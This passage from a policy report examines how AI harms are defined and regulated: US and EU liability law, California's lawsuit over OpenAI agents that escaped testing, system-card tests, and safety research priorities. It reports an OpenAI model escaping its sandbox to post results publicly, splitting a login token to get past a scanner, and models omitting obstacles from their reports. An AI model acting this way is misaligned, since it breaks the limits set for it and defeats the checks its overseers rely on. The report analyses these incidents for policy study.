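| Leaks of personal data | EU data protection law; California's privacy law | Companies that process the data | A general federal law; protection in California for much public information |
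| Harm from military use | Laws of war | Governments | A defendant whom victims can realistically sue |
| Gradual loss of human influence | None directly | Nobody | A duty to measure it, and a way to act on the results |

The defence is therefore fairly strong for individual injuries but weak for harms that nobody suffers individually. Even where it is strong, much of the other law binds the user of a model or the platform around it, and leaves the developer to general liability law.

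### SB 53's penalties and the complaint about Astra

SB 53's penalties are low for the companies that can owe them. A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a false statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Amendments in September 2025 lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The smallest company that could owe the penalty has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that.

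Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but a person harmed by a model can't collect anything under the penalty clause. The clause also covers only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report critical safety incidents too, but the act sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the act at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's analysis. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model and assign it risk tiers. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention these tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas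 Project says has no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI did not assess the models for a danger that its own agents had just made widely known.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It describes the governance framework as an explanation of how its existing practices match what regulators require, which would make the framework mostly a guide to the older document. But SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework too, and to publish summaries of its assessments under the framework.

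OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the fault is in its published summaries. If it never assessed Astra for loss of control, it broke its framework, which is more serious. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the Midas Project can't compel OpenAI to say. Even if a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

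### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach that the state had decided was not reportable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither is specific to AI, and the nuisance statute dates from 1872. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute.

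The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, even though it knew the models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

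The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own safety policies, including the continuous monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A voluntary framework can thus acquire legal force through the ordinary rule against misleading the public. The state is trying to penalise OpenAI for a gap between its manifest concept of safety and its operative one. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements wouldn't help OpenAI, because the test under the Unfair Competition Law is whether the public was likely to be deceived, whatever the company intended.

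The nuisance claim goes further because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, and the state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with an internet-connected computer. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the incident "was entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger before anybody is hurt, a power that SB 53 doesn't expressly give to any court.

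California's courts have been receptive to this kind of claim. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, when selling it was legal. Other states are more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer, ruling that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. It is unclear how far either approach would extend to an experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

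Under AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously. The law bars this defense for any company that developed or used the AI system.

The fine is hard to predict because it depends on what counts as one violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted all of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire reports, each defendant would owe about $44 million. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants court orders about how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably affect the company more than any of these sums.

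OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The state sees the same publications as evasive. Its complaint says OpenAI's response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

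Other states acted earlier. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach and wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection laws. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

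The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It can act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's longstanding policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The agency may therefore add up harms across millions of users, which SB 53's single-incident rule prevents. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general rule against harmful practices.

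### The chatbot cases

The families suing over chatbots also rely mostly on old law. The Raines' claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, include negligence, strict liability for a defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a far more demanding standard than avoiding mass casualties.

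The range of lawsuits has widened since the first suicide cases. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt and alleges that GPT-4o encouraged it. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT harmed a man through medical advice, repeatedly misdiagnosing him and persuading him that going to a doctor could kill him.

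Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a plaintiff who was not herself a user. She says that the chatbot fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing to restrict his account. The man was later arrested and charged over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

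Florida has sued OpenAI on behalf of the public, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing its risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If he succeeded, that would change executives' incentives more than a $1 million penalty on a company could.

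Nobody knows whether courts will accept these theories, which McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, called "untested". Its overview includes a plaintiff's argument that ChatGPT practises psychotherapy without a licence. The argument is inventive, but a court would have to treat a style of conversation as a medical service to accept it. The defendants can argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, or that a person who was already suicidal would have died anyway.

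The case that got furthest was Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat Character.ai's output as protected speech. In January 2026, before any verdict, the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement compensates the victims but doesn't establish what the law requires of other developers.

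### Obeying a statute and taking reasonable care

Under American law, obeying every AI statute in force would help a developer's defence in these cases without deciding them. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the common law for judges. Under section 16 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still find a company negligent for not taking further precautions. The volume on products liability has a matching rule for defects.

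Breaking a statute has a much stronger effect. A company that violates a safety law without an excuse is generally negligent for that reason alone, if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. Obeying the statute is therefore close to necessary for reasonable care but not sufficient. Courts arrived at this relation between F and S long before anyone wrote a frontier safety framework.

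Courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a company can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. In that case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have heard about by radio. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the judges still held the owner responsible. One of them, Learned Hand, later expressed negligence as an inequality. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If monitoring costs $1 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss, then P × L is $5 million and omitting the monitoring is negligent, even if every competitor omits it and no statute requires it.

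Compliance also helps a developer's defense more when the statute addresses the risk at issue. A developer sued over a suicide gains little by proving that it followed SB 53, which was not meant to prevent suicides. Proof that it followed SB 243 should count for more, though a jury could still decide that the chatbot ought to have ended the conversation.

Liability in principle covers every harm that has a victim, with no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend on prevention at most a twentieth of what the risk would justify. This is a good argument for special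 rules about catastrophe, and it also supports leaving smaller harms to the courts, as long as victims can still sue over them.

### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make such suits easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The injuries covered include medically recognised damage to mental health.

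Under the directive, a court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The court may still find a defect in a product that meets every rule, though it takes that compliance into account. Compliance with the law is a full defence only when the law required the feature that caused the harm. A developer that chose its own thresholds under the Code of Practice could hardly use that defence.

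Other provisions address problems common with AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after release. Most countries will still let a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter for models whose behaviour surprises their makers.

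Under the directive, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, so the older rules apply to it unless OpenAI changes it substantially after 9 December. It is also unclear whether the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours and one reader had a toxic reaction. A developer might argue that a chatbot's medical advice is likewise only information, but this is probably the weaker argument, because a chatbot generates its advice rather than printing a columnist's.

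### Bills that would shield developers

Some bills would shield developers from liability if they meet set requirements. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use in their work. A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors professionals make when using its product if it published a model card and the model's design specification, and documented for professionals what the model can and can't do. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering an important new kind of failure. Developers could still be sued for recklessness or fraud. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

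Supporters argue that a doctor who knows a tool's limits should decide when to trust it. American courts already apply similar reasoning to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor has usually met its duty to the patient. Supporters also expect immunity to lead developers to publish documents they would otherwise keep secret. The main objection is that disclosing a defect does not fix it. A developer could disclose that its model misreads one scan in 200, sell the model unchanged and leave doctors to pay for the mistakes, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

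Illinois SB 3444 went further and would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued for consistent rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic argued that a transparency law should include accountability, not exempt companies from it. Illinois then enacted its law on annual audits.

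Under the shield, victims' families could have sued if a carelessly released model contributed to 99 deaths, but not if it contributed to 100, provided that the developer had published the required documents on its website. The bill still had some justification, since a company facing a trillion-dollar claim would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. But the Price-Anderson Act, which has limited the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957, also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, whereas publishing safety reports provides no money for victims.

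Both bills would also weaken developers' incentive to look for precautions beyond those in the documents. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that finds a cheap precaution missing from its framework has a reason to adopt it, because a jury may later ask why it didn't. With a shield, the developer would not be liable for a careless omission unless it was reckless.

### What federal preemption would remove

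Congress could also override, or preempt, state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a draft bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

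The words "targeting the development" would clearly cover SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. SB 243 would have a good chance of surviving, since it regulates how companies run chatbots. Consumer protection and nuisance law don't target AI. But California is asking a court in its suit to control how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and OpenAI would certainly argue that this amounts to targeting development.

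A Senate draft reported in September looks stronger and broader. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such an override could remove SB 243 along with SB 53. Whether the duty of care made up for that loss would depend on which harms it covered and whether injured people could enforce it.

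Companies have a fair point that complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, and some state rules may contradict each other. State officials reply that Congress has not yet replaced the state laws it would preempt. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that they stressed the risks to children and the need for states to use existing laws as well as new ones. Anyone who supports both preemption and a narrow federal definition of catastrophe has to explain which other laws will cover the harms outside that definition.

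Federal approval can block lawsuits, depending on how Congress writes the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter couldn't sue its manufacturer under state law, because federal regulators had approved the device before sale and the statute barred states from adding requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection keep her damages, although the same regulators had approved the drug's label. The statute on drugs had no comparable bar. If Congress gives an agency the power to clear frontier models for release, a clause like the one in *Riegel* could let a developer whose model passed a test for catastrophic risks use the approval as a defence against lawsuits over harms the test never examined.

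## What gets tested before release

Leading AI companies test their models for many harms that aren't in their frameworks. They publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. A company's definition of severe harm therefore affects how it responds to a bad result more than which tests it runs, because the company has usually set a threshold for action only for the few dangers in its framework.

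### The hazards in two system cards

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. The table below counts hazards, meaning kinds of harm or failure, so five tests of one hazard count once. The hazards come from the cards' headings and the companies' summaries of their results. A hazard counts as tied to a company's framework if the company uses the results to decide whether the model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, or to make a risk finding that the framework requires.

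| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; catastrophic misalignment |
| Tested without a threshold | Self-harm and mental health crises; violence and gore; sexual content for minors; eating disorders; age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges; emotional reliance; jailbreaks; prompt injection; poor health advice; false statements of fact; fraud and other harmful requests to agents; breaking restrictions; deceiving users; unauthorised messages between agents; metagaming; evading monitors | Cyberattacks; jailbreaks; illegal substances; tracking and surveillance; influence operations; child safety; mental health; bias and political slant; election integrity; malicious requests to agents; prompt injection |
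| Count | 3 tied, at least 16 others | 3 tied, at least 11 others |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else.)

The totals depend on how finely each company divides its headings, so they don't show which company tests more. The imbalance within each card would remain under most ways of counting. The companies do run tests on suicide, child safety and bias, which the laws on catastrophe leave out, but they set no thresholds for them.

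Some tests in the second row still matter to the framework because they help a company judge its safeguards. For example, a model poses a greater biological risk if it is easy to jailbreak. According to the outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 includes jailbreak results in its Preparedness Framework assessment and covers "Model Safety and Behavior" in a separate chapter. Even for the tracked dangers, not every test counts towards a threshold. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests used to assess the High or Critical level from "additional informational assessments".

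This is clearer than what companies published a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly linked its thresholds to specific tests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did require its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. But xAI had not connected either limit to a particular way a disaster could happen, so it was hard to say what passing would prevent.

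A test can also affect a release when the company's framework sets no threshold for it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which its Astra models had to pass before employees could use them widely as coding agents. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company restricts access to its strongest models partly because of that risk. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic sells under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. At least on cyberattacks, Anthropic uses a broader definition of safety in practice than the one in its framework.

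### What a bad result leads to

Some recent bad test results led to changes before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of biological safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of the model on 26 October. One version, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, before the release on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a second layer of protection while the first still worked.

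OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than earlier models, and it changed how the model responds to high-risk requests. According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the new models were also "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released them anyway and said in its launch announcement that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the problem.

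Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 despite reporting several setbacks. The model did worse than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and about influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards customers get, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. The declines may well have been small, and the safeguards may have made up for them. But the summary doesn't show how low the refusal rate would have to fall before Anthropic held the model back.

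These cases are consistent with the idea that laboratories fix bad results on weapons and hacking but mostly just report other bad results, though there are too few cases to conclude much more. System cards are also a biased sample, because a model that fails badly enough never gets a launch card. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, and readers can't count such decisions from the cards of released models.

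The two kinds of test also differ in design. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests for dangerous capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit of what it can do. It tests for disallowed content and poor handling of mental health at the lowest settings, because most people use the model that way. Each choice suits its purpose. But the tests don't show how many people get a bad answer either, which matters for harms below catastrophe. OpenAI builds its main set from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

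### How few tests the framework asks for

The cards contain much that the Preparedness Framework doesn't require. To work out what the framework itself calls for, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used affordance theory, which studies how the design of a thing makes some actions easy and others hard or impossible. In the theory's terms, a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt "requests" that action, while one that won't start until then "demands" it. They applied the same distinctions to the clauses of the April 2025 framework.

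One analysis of OpenAI's safety framework took its list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into seven domains and 24 categories. The domains include discrimination, privacy, misinformation, malicious users, economic harm and technical failure. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories, requests research in another three, and merely allows OpenAI to test in the remaining 18. It demands evaluation in none of them, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources and can act without it.

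OpenAI's count of three categories matches its number of tracked dangers only by coincidence. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons share one category in the repository, while AI self-improvement touches two. If the repository had given each type of weapon its own category, OpenAI's count would have been higher with no change to the framework. Some of the 24 categories, such as competition between developers, aren't properties of a model that anyone could test before release. A count also gives each category the same weight, whether it covers mass killing or overreliance on a chatbot.

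The "3 of 24" count also covers only what OpenAI promised in the framework, which it measures fairly, so it is a poor measure of what the company did. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested two models of that period, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, hallucinations and other problems that the framework doesn't cover.

Their stronger conclusion, that the framework guarantees nothing, is harder to defend now. Calling it "materially nothing more than a PDF file" was reasonable in September 2025, but California has since sued OpenAI partly for failing to follow the framework. They also rely on a May 2024 announcement to say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, but he left it that September. The board can still reverse his decisions, but their basic point about him holds because no clause stops him from releasing a model against the advisory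 group's advice.

They also criticise OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track, including the requirement that a danger be measurable. That requirement is partly circular, because whether anyone can measure a harm depends on whether somebody has paid to develop a test. If a company waits for good tests before it tracks a harm, but puts most of its effort into tests for harms it already tracks, other harms may go untracked for a long time.

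### Manipulation and monitoring after release

OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, which it dropped from the Preparedness Framework and later had to cover by law. It calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", meaning that the field is too young for tiers like those for weapons. At least for influence operations, OpenAI also prefers to monitor its service after release, which can reveal coordinated accounts that no test of the model would show.

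Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses risk tiers to judge whether a model's remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and will not deploy the model if it does. The framework has no tier for manipulation, so it's hard to see what test result before release could stop a model for manipulation risk. OpenAI has written tiers for loss of control, but it describes these as exploratory too, except for the part about self-improvement.

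Anthropic has shown that companies can test before release how well a model plans and runs a covert influence campaign, using a simulation. To measure the underlying skill, it tested a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training and found it more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. The November card also had a section on influence campaigns, as the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) confirms. A simulation can't measure whether real voters would change their minds, but it can show whether a new model is much better at running these campaigns than the last one, which would be useful for a company to know before millions of people have the model.

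Monitoring works only on a service the company controls, and only after somebody has started the campaign. OpenAI's argument for monitoring is good, but it doesn't show that testing before release would be useless.

### Tests that came after failures

In two cases OpenAI developed tests because something had already gone wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT very sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and encouraging people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In an account published that May, the company said that its automated tests had looked good and trial users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that something about the model's manner was off. OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable results, but none of the tests behind that decision measured sycophancy.

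Because flattery doesn't help anyone make a weapon, the update would have passed every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from judgement rather than measurement. That October it promised to add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. Its August 2026 update was the first to include a dedicated set of tests for users under 18, and the Astra card a few weeks later listed emotional reliance among six such categories.

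The withdrawal was probably only part of the reason for these tests. The Raine family had sued in August 2025, and the public had become much more worried about teenagers and chatbots. Emotional reliance also differs somewhat from flattery, since a blunt chatbot could still become somebody's only confidant. But users met the problem first, and about six months passed before OpenAI committed to a standard test for one of the related harms.

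The other case is harder to blame on a narrow definition of harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unsupervised for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees monitored access, and the model began doing things that none of the tests had predicted.

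In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal chat, but the contest rules called for submitting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at that point. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

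In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the scoring server. A scanner blocked the command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and put them back together when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

These failures are examples of loss of control, a danger that companies' frameworks do cover. OpenAI's tests missed them because the tests were suited to models that work for shorter periods. Each step can look harmless when a tester or an automatic check examines it alone, and what the model is trying to do is clear only from the whole sequence.

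OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which had been a weakness, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the bad cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Doing better on the tests built from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in actual use, and there is no such evidence for most safety tests.

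OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it linked its own models to the break-in at Hugging Face. The statement may have been accurate, because it covered only employees' use of one model and the breach occurred during hacking tests. But OpenAI had built its new tests from failures it already knew about, and the next serious failure, the breach, happened in a different setting.

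### How an outside index ranks the companies

Assessors outside the companies can choose a wider definition of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence, apply their own weights and give each company a grade from A to F in each domain. The institute then averages the grades. The "current harms" domain covers scores on public safety tests, user privacy, watermarks for AI-generated content, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and how a company responds to serious incidents. This edition added military use to the domain.

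"Risk assessment" is mostly about dangerous capabilities. It covers the tests for those capabilities, how hard testers push a model, trials of how much a model helps real people, and access for outside testers.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
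| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

Some companies rank differently on current harms and on catastrophic risk. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do better than Meta on current harms and worse on risk assessment. The order of DeepSeek and xAI also reverses between the two. Converting the letter grades in those two columns to ranks gives a correlation of about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the three leaders, who are ahead in both. Among the other six, the correlation is about −0.35, though six companies with such coarse grades are too few to prove anything.

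The difference may come partly from how the institute collects evidence. Anyone can run a public safety test on Z.ai's model, but only Z.ai can disclose how it checked for weapons knowledge before a release. An F for risk assessment could therefore mean that a company tested badly or that it published little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have also published no frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute says their framework grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation.

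The institute is also an advocate. One indicator credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, although this doesn't affect the two columns compared here. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's grades don't reflect the Hugging Face breach.

Even so, the wider definition covers facts that a capability test would not reveal. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but gave it the best grade of the nine on current harms. The best overall grade was a C+.

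### The cost of testing for more

A company could reply that tests take time and money, and that irreversible harms should come first. This argument is persuasive for the most demanding tests. SecureBio's assessment took 18 days and needed special versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. A trial with volunteers in a real laboratory takes far longer. No company could run tests like these for every hazard in the table.

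Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out tests that replay conversations and score the replies. Building a good test takes work, but running it again on the next model costs little more than the computing. The large companies already run many of these tests, so their main added expense would be the delay if a bad result could stop a release.

Delays could become a serious problem if every test had the power to block a release. Suppose a company runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a good model. At least one alarm would go off for 87 per cent of good models (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A company could set firm limits only for the worst of the ordinary harms, such as encouraging suicide, and let a named executive override a limit only by explaining the decision in writing. Publishing the explanations would also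 let outsiders see which harms count in practice.

The appeal to irreversible harm makes more sense for some releases than for others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, so it can leave some problems to be found after launch if it finds them quickly. OpenAI found out quickly because the flattery was so blatant that people laughed at it online. A model that made lonely users slightly more dependent every month wouldn't attract that kind of attention, so the company would need to look for the effect deliberately. A company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it has reason to test more before release, even for harms that a company hosting its own model could correct later.

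## What gets researched and funded as AI safety

Researchers build tests for harms that their field takes seriously and that they can get funding to study. How universities and funders define "AI safety" therefore affects what companies can measure years later.

### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that safety researchers often work with a narrower idea of their field than they profess, also ask which idea would be the best one to have. They compare three:

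- The Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. Bias, privacy and biological weapons all count.
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception: research belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

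They argue that a good conception should explain why the projects everybody already calls AI safety belong together, and that it should help reduce harm.

The field includes philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power and engineers who write software to detect unusual inputs. They share the aim of preventing harm. Preventing catastrophe describes the field less well, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to harms of any size. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in the text the models learned from. A definition limited to catastrophe would cover the bomb-making instructions but not the hate speech, although they are part of the same problem. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophers' work, along with proposals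 such as licensing the largest training runs.

This argument works well against a definition of AI safety that covers only catastrophe. It is weaker against one that stresses catastrophe without excluding other risks, such as a 2021 definition by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that puts the "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to judge which conception of AI safety would reduce harm the most. The first chooses its projects and policy advisers by how much they would reduce harm of any kind. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically reject some good projects.

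They also argue that, under the Catastrophic Conception, a team experimenting on today's models must make the case that its results will carry over to future systems before its work counts as safety research. Most researchers who make that case will already accept the conception, so similar and equally useful experiments by others get left out.

### Priorities in a field that covers every harm

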